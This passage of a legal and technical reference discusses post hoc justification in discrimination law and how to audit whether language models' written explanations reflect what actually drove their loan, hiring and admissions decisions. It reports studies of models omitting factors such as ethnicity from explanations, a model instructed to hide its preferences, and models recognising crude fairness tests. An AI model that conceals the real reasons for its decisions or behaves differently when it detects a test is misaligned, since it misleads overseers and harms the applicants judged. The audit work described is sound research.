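DWP published its assessment after years of pressure. DWP's *TM26* (2023), a letter to MPs, promised that the department's next annual accounts would include a first assessment of bias. MPs later found that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, examined 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's automated systems and found that DWP had fully answered only seven. The documents DWP released included an earlier equality analysis of the advances model, which had already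 found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

The department argues that fraudsters could use details of the model to avoid detection. This is a good reason to keep the inputs and the cutoff secret, but not to withhold the number of referrals, which would not help anyone write a convincing false claim.

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the results were by protected characteristic. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That may be accurate, since the advances model refers requests for a check before payment. But the reply included none of the figures the MP had asked for.

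In July 2026, DWP also wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about an effectiveness assessment of the model (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). Anyone judging the model now should also read that letter, because the disparities above date from 2024–25, before the promised retraining.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is also testing a model that would choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. A mistaken referral by this model could do more harm, because it would put a person's regular income in question and not just an advance.

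### What a complete file would contain

A complete file would let a judge check each stage of the test without relying on the department's summary. The table compares such a file with what DWP has published about the advances model.

| What the file needs | What DWP has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the rule | Its purpose and how staff handle referrals | The inputs, the cutoff and the training data |
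| The aim, with the size of the problem | Fraud and error of £0 to £60 million a year | A direct measurement from random checks |
| Evidence that the rule works | A ratio of 2.9, about 7,000 rejections and savings under £5 million | The number of referrals, the share that were correct and the running cost |
| Disparities for every protected group | Ratios for age and nationality | Figures for the other characteristics, or a plan to collect them |
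| A check of the standard applied to each group | Average accuracy of referrals | Results just above and just below the cutoff |
| Alternatives, with test results | Doing nothing and checking everyone | Other models, inputs and cutoffs, with the fraud and disparity for each |
| Effects on individuals | A median delay of one day | The longest delays, wrongful refusals and successful appeals |
| The weighing of benefit against harm | A conclusion that the model is proportionate | An explanation of why this much fraud prevention justifies this much disparity |
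| Conditions for changing or stopping | A promise to retrain | A deadline, a target and a decision on what happens if retraining fails |

The file should also include a legal analysis that classifies each characteristic correctly, and every document should have a date and a named author. DWP could keep the inputs and the cutoff in a part that only courts and regulators may read. The IMA's visit shows that the department can already share such material in confidence.

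## When a reason given after the decision still counts

The Department for Work and Pensions had used the advances model for years before it published its reasons for keeping it. Such delays are common because few organisations write out a full justification until someone challenges them. Courts accept late reasons in some cases and refuse to consider them in others, depending mostly on whether the legal test concerns the rule or the people who made the decision.

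### Later justifications in Britain

In *Cadman v Health and Safety Executive* (2004), a female inspector earned about £35,000 while four men in the same grade earned between £39,000 and £44,000. Her employer's pay system rewarded length of service, and the women in her grade had generally served for less time than the men. The English Court of Appeal held that an employer can rely on a justification that it did not consciously have in mind when it set the pay.

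The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes* (2012). A law firm made its partners retire at 65, and one of them claimed direct age discrimination, which British law allows an organisation to justify. The firm said that the rule gave younger solicitors a prospect of promotion and spared it from expelling older partners for poor performance. Lady Hale wrote that an aim has to be the rule's actual objective, but that it may be an "ex post facto rationalisation". These statements are hard to reconcile, but they probably mean that a firm may state an aim later if the rule really serves it.

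A late justification is harder to prove, as *R (Elias) v Secretary of State for Defence* (2006) shows. The government had offered £10,000 each to British civilians whom Japan interned during the Second World War, but only if they, a parent or a grandparent had been born in the United Kingdom. Diana Elias, a British subject born in Hong Kong, did not qualify. The Court of Appeal accepted that the government could try to justify the rule afterwards, but the government lost. Officials had not considered at the time whether the rule discriminated indirectly, so there was little evidence that they had weighed its effects or looked for a less discriminatory way to identify people with close links to Britain.

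Section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010* also requires British public bodies to have due regard to equality when they make decisions, and they cannot meet this duty afterwards. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police force had breached the duty by using facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex, although the court did not find that it was biased. A welfare office could therefore act unlawfully by checking its model too late, even if the model is easy to justify.

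### The American demand for a genuine reason

The US Supreme Court took a much stricter approach in *United States v. Virginia* (1996). The Virginia Military Institute, a state college, admitted only men. Virginia argued that a single-sex college added to the variety of education in the state. The Court said a government's justification for treating the sexes differently must be "genuine, not hypothesized or invented post hoc in response to litigation". It found no persuasive evidence that Virginia had kept women out for the sake of variety, and it ruled against the state.

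This rule covers only part of American law. Courts uphold most economic legislation if they can think of any rational basis for it, even if no legislator had it in mind. In disparate impact cases, an employer may try to prove business necessity with a study it commissioned after the claim. The employer in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) hired a psychologist four months before the trial to show that its employment tests were job-related. He spent half a day at the plant and left its managers to carry out the study. The Supreme Court rejected the study because of its defects, and warned that judges must examine such studies with great care when an interested party controls them.

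The British and American rules conflict less than they seem to, because courts apply them to different questions. In an indirect discrimination claim, the court asks whether a rule is warranted, which is a question about normative reasons. If our lender's university variable predicts default, it does so whether the lender learned this in 2020 or in the week before the trial. When a court suspects intentional discrimination, it asks what motivated the decision, and a fact the decider learned only afterwards cannot have motivated it.

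*McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995) applied this reasoning to a dismissal. A newspaper fired a 62-year-old woman, who sued for age discrimination. During the lawsuit, the newspaper discovered that she had copied confidential documents and said it would have fired her for that. The Supreme Court held that this did not defeat her claim, because the employer "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have". The discovery could still reduce what she received. Similarly, if a lender refuses a woman and later finds that she has an unpaid loan, that debt may be a good reason not to lend to her now, but it did not cause the refusal.

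### Pretext

People who discriminate rarely say so, and American courts therefore need a way to test a respectable reason. Constangy's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas*, an article by an employment law firm, describes the framework from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) as the courts' primary method when the evidence is circumstantial. Percy Green, a Black mechanic, had taken part in a protest that blocked the roads to an aircraft manufacturer's plant. The company later refused to rehire him and cited the protest. The Supreme Court set out three steps:

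1. The claimant makes an initial case. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for a vacant job, that the company rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer states a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason. It has to produce some evidence for this reason but does not have to persuade the court that it is true.
3. The claimant tries to prove that the reason is a *pretext*, a false reason that conceals the real one.

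The Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired White workers who had done something comparably serious. Such uneven treatment is still among the most useful signs of pretext, but the claimant has to find comparable people who were treated better. According to Law360's *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit*, a teacher lost his claim because he had not shown that his school treated teachers of other races better.

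Shifting explanations are another sign that a stated reason may not be the real one. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court found that prosecutors had removed Black jurors because of race, partly because their explanations had changed over the years. But inconsistency does not guarantee a trial. *Justices Won't Review Ex-DePaul Instructor's Race Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Court declined to hear the case of an Arab American instructor who relied on a university's inconsistent explanations for letting him go.

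Courts also look for departures from normal procedure, such as a skipped interview, and for suspicious timing. An employer that gives many reasons has an advantage, because the claimant may have to discredit most of them. A 58-year-old White policy director lost his case against Miami-Dade County because he failed to refute enough of its justifications, according to Bloomberg Law's *Miami-Dade Defeats Older White Employee’s Biased Firing Lawsuit* (2025).

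Proving that a reason is false does not necessarily prove discrimination. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the employer's reasons for dismissing a Black supervisor but thought the real motive might have been personal dislike. The Supreme Court held that a judge or jury may infer discrimination from a false reason but does not have to. Many appeals courts also accept a mistaken reason if the employer honestly believed it. For example, an employer that dismisses someone because it wrongly believes he stole may have made a bad decision, but its motive was still the supposed theft.

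### The petitions against the framework

Critics say that Congress never wrote these steps into Title VII and that courts use them to dismiss cases too early. A judge may normally end a case before trial only if no important fact is genuinely in dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Top Workplace Discrimination Cases for Lawyers to Track in 2026* explains that a claimant who has to prove pretext at that point faces a heavier burden, and that two federal appeals courts have already relaxed their use of the pretext test.

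Justice Thomas argued for revisiting the framework when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Hittle v. City of Stockton* in 2025. That case concerned a fire chief who lost his job after attending a church-sponsored event during working hours, according to SHRM's *Supreme Court Denies Review of Religious Bias Case*. Justice Gorsuch joined him, but the Court has since refused several invitations to act:

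- On 12 January 2026 it turned down Julio Licinio, who had sued the State University of New York. Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented him, pointed to suspicious timing and to an admission by a university representative about why he was demoted. The Court acted without comment or dissent, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026).
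- In May it declined another case about the framework's "continued viability", as Mealey's' *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More* (2026) reports.
- In the autumn it refused to hear a Black career counsellor who had also asked it to reconsider the framework, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*.

Two further petitions, from William Shelton and Emily Laughlin, were due for consideration on 28 September 2026. Law360's *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test* describes both as calls to end the framework, so anyone who relies on it should check the outcome. Shelton is a Black police officer whose employer said it dismissed him over rap videos he had posted online. He also asked the narrower question of whether the third step requires a claimant to disprove the employer's reason, according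 to Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway Part 2*.

This question matters even if the framework survives. Since 1991, Title VII has made an employer liable if race was a motivating factor in a decision, even if it was not the only one. A claimant could therefore accept that the videos were a real reason and still argue that the employer would have forgiven a White officer. If courts require the claimant to show that the stated reason is false, he may lose a claim that the statute allows.

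The justices can decline a case for many reasons, so the Court's refusals do not amount to approval of the framework. Even if the Court abandons it, inconsistent reasons and uneven treatment will still be evidence of the employer's motive.

### Choosing the criteria to fit the candidate

The word "pretext" suggests a person who knows the real reason and hides it. Psychologists have found that people can also arrive at a convenient reason without noticing.

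In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked each evaluator to assess one applicant for police chief. The applicant was either a man or a woman, and was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. Evaluators changed their view of what the job required, rather than crediting the man and the woman with different strengths. They rated education as more important when the man had it than when he lacked it, but did not do the same for the woman. In a second experiment, about a professorship in women's studies, the redefinition favoured the female applicant. Evaluators who felt most sure of their objectivity tended to be more biased.

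The third experiment tested a remedy. Some evaluators had to commit to how important each criterion was before they learned the applicant's sex. They showed no discrimination, while those who did not commit still favoured the man. This is good evidence that the shifting criteria helped to cause the bias, rather than only justifying it afterwards. But the samples were small and the applicants were invented, so it is more certain that committing first reduces the bias than that it eliminates it.

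Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) found a similar pattern in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*. They asked male students to choose a manager for a construction company from two applicants, one with more education and the other with more experience.

| Who had more education | Chose that applicant | Called education the most important factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of the applicants not given | 76% | 48% |
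| The man | 75% | 50% |
| The woman | 43% | 22% |

Either criterion is a defensible reason for choosing a manager, so we can detect the bias only by comparing the groups, not from one student's answer.

A lender can use the same remedy by making its loan officers write down, before they open any files, how much weight they will give to debt, income and time in the current job. An officer who then excuses high debt for one applicant has to explain the exception. But committing beforehand only stops people from adjusting the criteria to the candidate. Duke Power's diploma requirement was fixed in advance and still excluded Black workers without a good reason. Someone who knows which group has more debt can also choose biased weights before seeing any names.

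### People who misreport their own reasons

In *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, Sommers and Norton (2007) asked students and lawyers to play a prosecutor who had to remove one of two potential jurors. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other had doubts about statistical evidence. When the journalist was Black and the other juror White, 77% of participants removed the journalist. When the researchers swapped the races, 53% did. Very few participants mentioned race when they explained their choice, and most cited the journalist's articles or the other juror's doubts.

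The experiment cannot show how many of them were lying, since people who know that race is a forbidden reason may keep quiet about it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem with a task in which people had no obvious motive to lie. They were studying *choice blindness*, a failure to notice that one has received something other than what one chose. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about 13% of the switches at the time. Otherwise they usually explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

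Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) found much the same with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment but, in some trials, first interviewed people to help them carefully recall how they had chosen. People detected 80% of the switches after this interview, compared with 33% without it. Choosing a face is also easier to forget than refusing someone a mortgage. These results support asking deciders for their reasons promptly and in detail, and checking the answers against their other decisions, but they do not show that every later explanation is invented.

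### What a later reason can prove about an AI system

A later justification works best for a fixed scoring formula. If our lender's formula has not changed, an analyst can still test the rule that produced the refusals three years later. The analyst may find a sound reason for a variable that the builders chose on a hunch. A British court could accept that reason as a justification, and the hunch would matter only if it concerned ethnic origin.

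A language model that reads whole applications is different because nobody has written down a rule for it. Suppose it refuses 100 people, and the lender then says its rule is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. That rule may be lawful, but if only 85 of the 100 had debts that high, something else produced the other 15 refusals, and the rule cannot justify them.

Even if a rule about high debts matched every past refusal, the lender could not be sure the model had followed it. If the applicants with high debts were also the ones who had recently changed jobs, a rule about job changes would fit the refusals equally well. The lender could not then tell which rule the model would follow for an applicant who has high debts but has worked for the same company for ten years. A reason written afterwards can therefore show that a rule is lawful without showing that the system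 followed it or will follow it next time.

The signs of pretext also need some adjustment for language models. Uneven application is still good evidence, as in the religion experiment, where a model gave opposite answers to two applications with the same debt ratio. Shifting reasons are weaker evidence, because a language model's output is partly random and its explanations can change from run to run. Such changes show that the explanations are unreliable, but not that the model is hiding a bad motive. A long list of reasons should do little to help a lender's case, since a model can write ten as easily as one.

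The protection for honest mistakes is more troubling. A manager may read the model's explanation, sincerely believe that debt caused the refusal, and say so in court. An American court that asks only whether the employer was honest might find no pretext, even though the applicant's race changed the model's answer. To avoid this, the court would have to ask what influenced the model as well as what the manager believed.

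The lender can at least make its reason count for future decisions. It can adopt the 40% limit as a written rule, calculate each applicant's debt ratio outside the model, and require a second, recorded reason before the model refuses anyone below the limit. It would then have committed itself to the rule before seeing the next applicant. It would still owe an explanation to the 15 people it has already refused.

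## Testing whether the stated reason drove the decision

Every applicant a model refused may have had high debts, even if debt caused none of the refusals. To find the cause, an auditor has to change the applications and see which decisions change. The auditor needs only permission to submit applications and collect the answers, not access to the model's internal calculations.

The procedure has six steps:

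1. Get the lender's criteria in writing before testing anything. Otherwise the lender could claim that whatever the audit uncovers was a criterion all along.
2. Make pairs of applications that differ in one feature.
3. Count how many decisions flip, and in which direction.
4. Check whether the reasons given for the flipped decisions mention the feature.
5. Remove the reason that the model did give, and see whether the decision changes.
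6. Ask someone who has read the reasons to predict the model's decisions on new applications.

Research of this kind on language models goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023).

### A worked example

Suppose our lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and writes a short explanation of its decision. The lender says the model considers only income, debts and repayment history. The auditor takes 2,000 applications and makes two versions of each, identical except for a sentence that places the applicant in group A or group B.

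| | Approved as B | Refused as B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as A | 1,240 | 84 |
| Refused as A | 36 | 640 |

The model approves 1,324 applications in the group A version and 1,276 in the group B version, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. It decides 1,880 pairs the same way, so the evidence comes from the 120 flips. If ethnic origin made no difference, about 60 flips would go each way. *McNemar's test* measures how far the actual split departs from that:

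(84 − 36)² / (84 + 36) = 2,304 / 120 = 19.2

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 one time in 20, and a value of 19.2 or more about one time in 80,000. The auditor can therefore be confident that ethnic origin affected some decisions. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3.5 points.

The auditor then reads the explanations for the 120 flipped pairs. Only 15 pairs (12.5%) include an explanation that cites ethnic origin. The lender's list of criteria is therefore incomplete, and so are most of the explanations. In Britain the lender would probably face a finding of direct discrimination, because the model received applicants' ethnic origin and marked people down for it.

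The audit does not show which of the 120 applicants lost out because of ethnic origin. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so some decisions would have flipped even if the paired applications had been identical. Random flips should favour each group about equally often. If all 36 flips in group B's favour were random, roughly 36 of the 84 flips against it probably were too, and ethnic origin caused only the remaining 48. All 15 pairs that cite ethnic origin might be among those 48, which would raise the share citing it from 12.5% (15 of 120) to 31% (15 of 48).

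The audit also does not show that anyone lied, because lying requires an intention to mislead and the auditor has only compared decisions with the written explanations for them. People in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they had not made, with no apparent motive to lie. A model could also write a plausible explanation without any information about what had changed its answer.

An unmentioned factor may also be lawful. If the added sentence had been about a recent bankruptcy, the same figures would show that the model used a sensible criterion without reporting it. An American lender might still breach its duty to give accurate reasons, but it would not have denied anyone a loan for a bad reason.

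### Flips that happen anyway

An auditor can measure the random flips by running unchanged applications more than once. If rerunning the 2,000 applications flipped 70 decisions, ethnic origin would account for about 50 of the 120.

Current models can produce different shortlists when they score the same CVs again. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, score the same 572 CVs in seven separate runs. For each pool of candidates, the researchers averaged the scores across runs to get a reference shortlist of five. A typical run of Luna left out 30% of the candidates on that shortlist, and a typical run of Sol left out 18%.

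The researchers then added a name, or a stated gender, ethnicity or origin. Between 25% and 50% of Luna's original top-five candidates dropped off the shortlist, as did between 4% and 15% of Sol's. The shortlists changed by similar amounts in the reruns, which didn't add these details. Without that comparison, the figures would look like serious discrimination.

Neither model showed a statistically significant demographic effect on scores, but Ul Haq and colleagues warn that so much noise can hide a real effect. A third model, JEV, gave almost the same scores in every run, so the researchers could detect effects of less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

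### *Biases in the Blind Spot*

The religion experiment near the start of this reference comes from a larger study that automates most of the paired test. Arcuschin and colleagues look for what they call an *unverbalized bias*. A factor counts as one if it satisfies two conditions:

- Changing the factor flips significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other.
- The model cites the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

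They use "bias" descriptively, for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

Auditors normally test the factors they already suspect, but in this study a language model proposes the factors to test. The software groups similar applications, shows the model 30 examples, and asks what might influence a biased human evaluator. Another model then writes two versions of each application for each proposed factor. A further check discarded 42% of the proposed factors because their two versions differed in more than the intended way.

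The software next drops any factor that the tested model routinely cites. It applies McNemar's test to the others on growing samples, and stops early when the result is clear or a clear result has become very unlikely. Testing a hundred factors at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms, so the researchers divide the 5% by the number of factors.

They applied this to seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models decided whether to interview job applicants (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 applications) and admit students (1,500 applications). The table shows the largest effects in percentage points.

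| Task | Gender | Ethnicity | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5.1 towards women (Claude Sonnet 4) | 5.1 towards Black applicants (QwQ-32B) | 4.0 towards Spanish speakers (QwQ-32B) |
| Loans | 2.8 towards women (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 6.0 towards minority applicants (Claude Sonnet 4) | 4.8 towards applicants with good English (Gemma 3 27B) |
| University admissions | 6.0 towards women (QwQ-32B) | 5.8 away from applicants with White-sounding names (Gemma 3 12B) | None |

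The researchers found 52 effects, with an average size of 3.4 points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured minority applicants. Favouring these groups is no defence in Britain, where discrimination law also protects men and White people. The researchers caution that the direction of the effects may partly reflect the applications they used. Their hiring task covered only software engineering, for example, and the result might differ for nurses.

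A model's explanation can change to fit its decision, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application from Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called this income inconsistent with his job, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. The model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the responses where ethnicity flipped the decision.

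The religion case followed the same pattern, with two opposite readings of one debt ratio. Each explanation is sensible by itself. A human underwriter might well question a janitor's six-figure income, so a reviewer who saw only the refusal would probably have accepted it.

The method seems fairly reliable when it finds something. The researchers instructed a Gemma model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to hide that it was doing so. The software detected 85% of these hidden preferences and flagged none of the preferences that the model had been free to state openly. The method is less reliable when it finds nothing. Five runs on the same model and task all found a gender effect, but only two found an ethnic effect.

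For a third of the 52 effects, the published confidence interval includes zero, probably because the formula treats the two versions of each application as unrelated samples and so loses the advantage of pairing. The McNemar results are better evidence because that test accounts for the pairing.

A more serious weakness is that the software counts a statement that ethnicity is "not a factor" as a mention of ethnicity. A model could therefore use ethnicity, write that it didn't, and go undetected. Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unmentioned effects partly because it wrote about demographics so often. In one admissions case it cited them as a point in the applicant's favour. An auditor should therefore report every flip, and state separately how many of the explanations mentioned the feature.

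### What newer studies find

The seven models in that study date from 2025, and later studies conflict on whether there is an effect and whom it favours.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report the clearest null result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, credit files and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied only the person's name. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic effect. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval ruled out a gap much above half a point. When the models ranked several candidates, being listed first helped about as much as any demographic difference.

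This is good evidence that some of the large effects in older models have shrunk, but a name signals ethnicity less strongly than a sentence stating it. The models also gave only numbers as answers, mostly with their reasoning switched off, so the experiment could not test their explanations.

Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, did find an effect in decision models, a new type of product that returns a probability for each possible answer but no written explanation. Havinga tested six of them on yes-or-no questions about topics such as loans, transplants and visas. Changing the person in the question from a man to a woman changed between 1% and 3.5% of the top answers, and five of the six models were significantly more favourable to women. A lender that uses such a model has to get its reasons elsewhere, such as from a loan officer's guess, so those reasons need testing even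 more than the ones a language model gives for its own decisions.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. The male versions received estimates that were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average. The study used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

These pairs differed in the applicant's sex and also in how the applicant was described. In one example, Mrs Emily Walker was an "understanding" professional and a people manager, while Mr Ryan Allen was a "technical" professional and a technical lead. The researchers took 300 of the résumés and combined each name with each style of description. The masculine wording raised the salary in every case they tested. The male name, title and pronouns also raised it in three of four models when the model played an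 ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it played a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect an effect from the name, title and pronouns, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the wording, and a technical lead's job may justify higher pay.

Models can still treat groups differently when names are removed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised Singaporean résumés that still listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models could infer ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. Résumés with details typical of Chinese men ranked highest overall, and those with details typical of Malay and Indian women tended to rank lowest. An auditor who only swapped names would have missed this, so the pairs should also vary these details.

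These studies probably disagree because they tested different models, signals and decisions. A model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest lower salaries for them. A lender therefore cannot rely on a finding of no bias in a different model or task, and a claimant cannot assume that the lender's system has a bias reported in a published study.

Asking a model for reasons does not reliably make it fairer. When Tan and colleagues required a short explanation before each verdict, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups widened slightly, although some models improved. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) reports that longer reasoning tends to strengthen whichever answer a model was already more likely to give. Longer reasoning removes some verdict flips between paired cases and creates others.

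### Removing the stated reason

After looking for causes that the explanations leave out, the auditor tests whether the reasons they give affected the decisions. Suppose the lender's model cites high debts in 300 refusals. The auditor lowers the debts in those applications to a level that the lender's written criteria treat as safe, then resubmits the applications.

| What the auditor changes | Refusals that become approvals | Still refused |
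|---|---|---|
| Debts only | 210 | 90 |
| Every other reason the model gave, in the 90 still refused | 40 | 50 |

Debts made the difference in about 210 cases, apart from any random flips. The other 90 explanations may still be true, because an applicant may have both high debts and an unpaid loan, either of which would be enough for a refusal. Removing only one would then change nothing, so the auditor goes on to remove the other stated reasons as well. The 50 applications that the model still refuses are the real problem, because something the explanations do not mention must be enough for a refusal.

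Passing this test does not clear the lender of discrimination. In the religion case, lower debts might have got the applicant approved in both versions. The debts would then be a cause of the refusal, but religion would still have determined how much debt led to a refusal. American courts face a similar problem when an employer's stated reason is true but the employer would have excused the same conduct in someone of another race. An auditor has to report the results of both tests together, because a lender could otherwise truthfully cite only the one it passed.

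A change that only just crosses the lender's stated limit is a better test than a large one. If the auditor cuts an applicant's debts to zero, almost any lender would view the application more favorably, whatever reason it had given for refusing. If the lender says it refuses people whose debts exceed 40% of their income, the auditor should try 39% and 41%.

### Predicting decisions from the explanations

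A good explanation should help its reader predict how the model will treat the next applicant. Researchers can measure this by asking people or other models to predict the model's decisions, first without the explanation and then with it.

The largest recent test is more encouraging than the bias experiments. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models from 2025 on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five other models saw a decision on one case and had to predict the decision on the other. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

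gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Prediction accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much as a model's own, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. The model's own explanation gave a better result by 1.7 to 4.3 points of gain. The advantage is small but appeared in every family of models, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

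Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that a model's explanations helped both people and AI judges predict its answers to general-knowledge questions, though the models they studied are older. The benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the questions and on who was predicting. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and by about 15 for a stronger one, for which the explanation added less information.

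But Mayne and colleagues also found that 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It let the men die and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

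Cases like this were not typical. In a task about predicting people's incomes, explanations were more misleading than usual when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Most failures therefore look like difficulty describing a complicated judgment rather than attempts to hide a prejudice.

These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues, because an explanation can be a good guide on average and still omit the factor that matters in law. In our worked example, someone who did not know that ethnic origin affected the model would predict the same decision for both versions of each application, and would be right in 1,880 of 2,000 pairs. They would be wrong in only the remaining 6%, and some of those differences are random. A lender could therefore publish a high prediction score while its model marked down applicants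 from group B.

The auditor should therefore score the predictions separately for pairs that differ in a protected characteristic. If the score is high overall but low for those pairs, the lender's explanations are useful for most purposes but are poor evidence against a claim of discrimination.

### When only one thing changes

Paired tests can create applicants with combinations of traits that are rare in real life. The religion experiment included an applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, and the unusual combination, rather than the religion, may have affected the model's output. An auditor can reduce this risk by starting from real applications, using several names for each group, and asking people who know the community whether the altered versions are believable.

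Some critics object that the usual test compares a woman with a man who has the same finances, even though she might have earned more as a man. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a bank balance of 7,048 whom a bank refuses. Using assumptions about how sex affects pay and savings, they calculate that as a man she would have a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They then compare how the bank treated women similar to her with how it treated men similar to this hypothetical man. Because they compare several people on each side, they can add a confidence interval.

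A bank would reply that the second man is a better credit risk and that it did not set anyone's wages. That reply is fair if the accusation is that the model reacts to sex itself, and the ordinary paired test is the right test for that accusation. The alternative test is more useful for indirect discrimination, where a court asks whether a neutral rule about salary puts women at a disadvantage. It cannot settle whether that disadvantage is justified. It also depends on assumptions that the two sides may never agree on, and Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that no single causal model is known to be correct.

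### Sample sizes and recognisable tests

A quick check would miss an effect of two or three percentage points, which is large enough to matter to a lender with a million applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the smallest gap that an audit would detect four times out of five if a fifth of all pairs flip. The table gives their results.

| Pairs tested | One factor tested | Fifty factors tested |
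|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 400 | 6.3 points | 9.2 points |
| 800 | 4.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,600 | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |

A lender that tests 200 pairs and finds no gap has therefore shown very little. Our worked example needed fewer pairs than the table suggests because only 6% of its decisions flipped. With so little random variation, 2,000 pairs are enough to detect a gap of about 1.5 points. Auditors should calculate the smallest gap their test can detect before they run it, and publish that figure with the result.

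A model may also behave differently if the test is obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models several candidates who were identical except for a name or a minor detail such as a hobby, and later asked what the request had been for. The models described 89% of these requests as tests of fairness or bias, and ranked the candidates equally every time. When the researchers disguised the test by also varying the candidates' qualifications, the models described only 2% of the requests that way.

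The experiment shows how easily a model can detect a crude audit. The equal rankings do not prove that the models behaved better because they detected the test, since it is reasonable to rank identical candidates equally. It is safer to submit the two versions separately, mix them with ordinary applications, and avoid sentences that no real applicant would write.

### Who can run the audit

Running the paired test is easier than getting access to the system. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that needs only two queries to the hiring system for each decision, though it misses any proxy the auditor did not think to include. A rejected loan applicant has only the result of her own application. She cannot submit 4,000 altered applications to a bank, and she would probably get into trouble if she tried. The lender can do it easily, and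 a regulator or court could order the lender to let someone else do it.

The auditor needs to test the system the lender actually uses, including its instructions to the model, its cutoffs and any later review by staff. Testing the same language model through a public website is not enough, because different instructions may produce different decisions. The auditor also needs the explanations the lender originally gave its customers, not new ones written for the audit.

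A lender that rents its model from another company may not control the model it audits. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated the same test three times over 13 months, using models that decided whether to invest in start-ups. A year later, the providers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the service that Facchini used. The fourth had kept its name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

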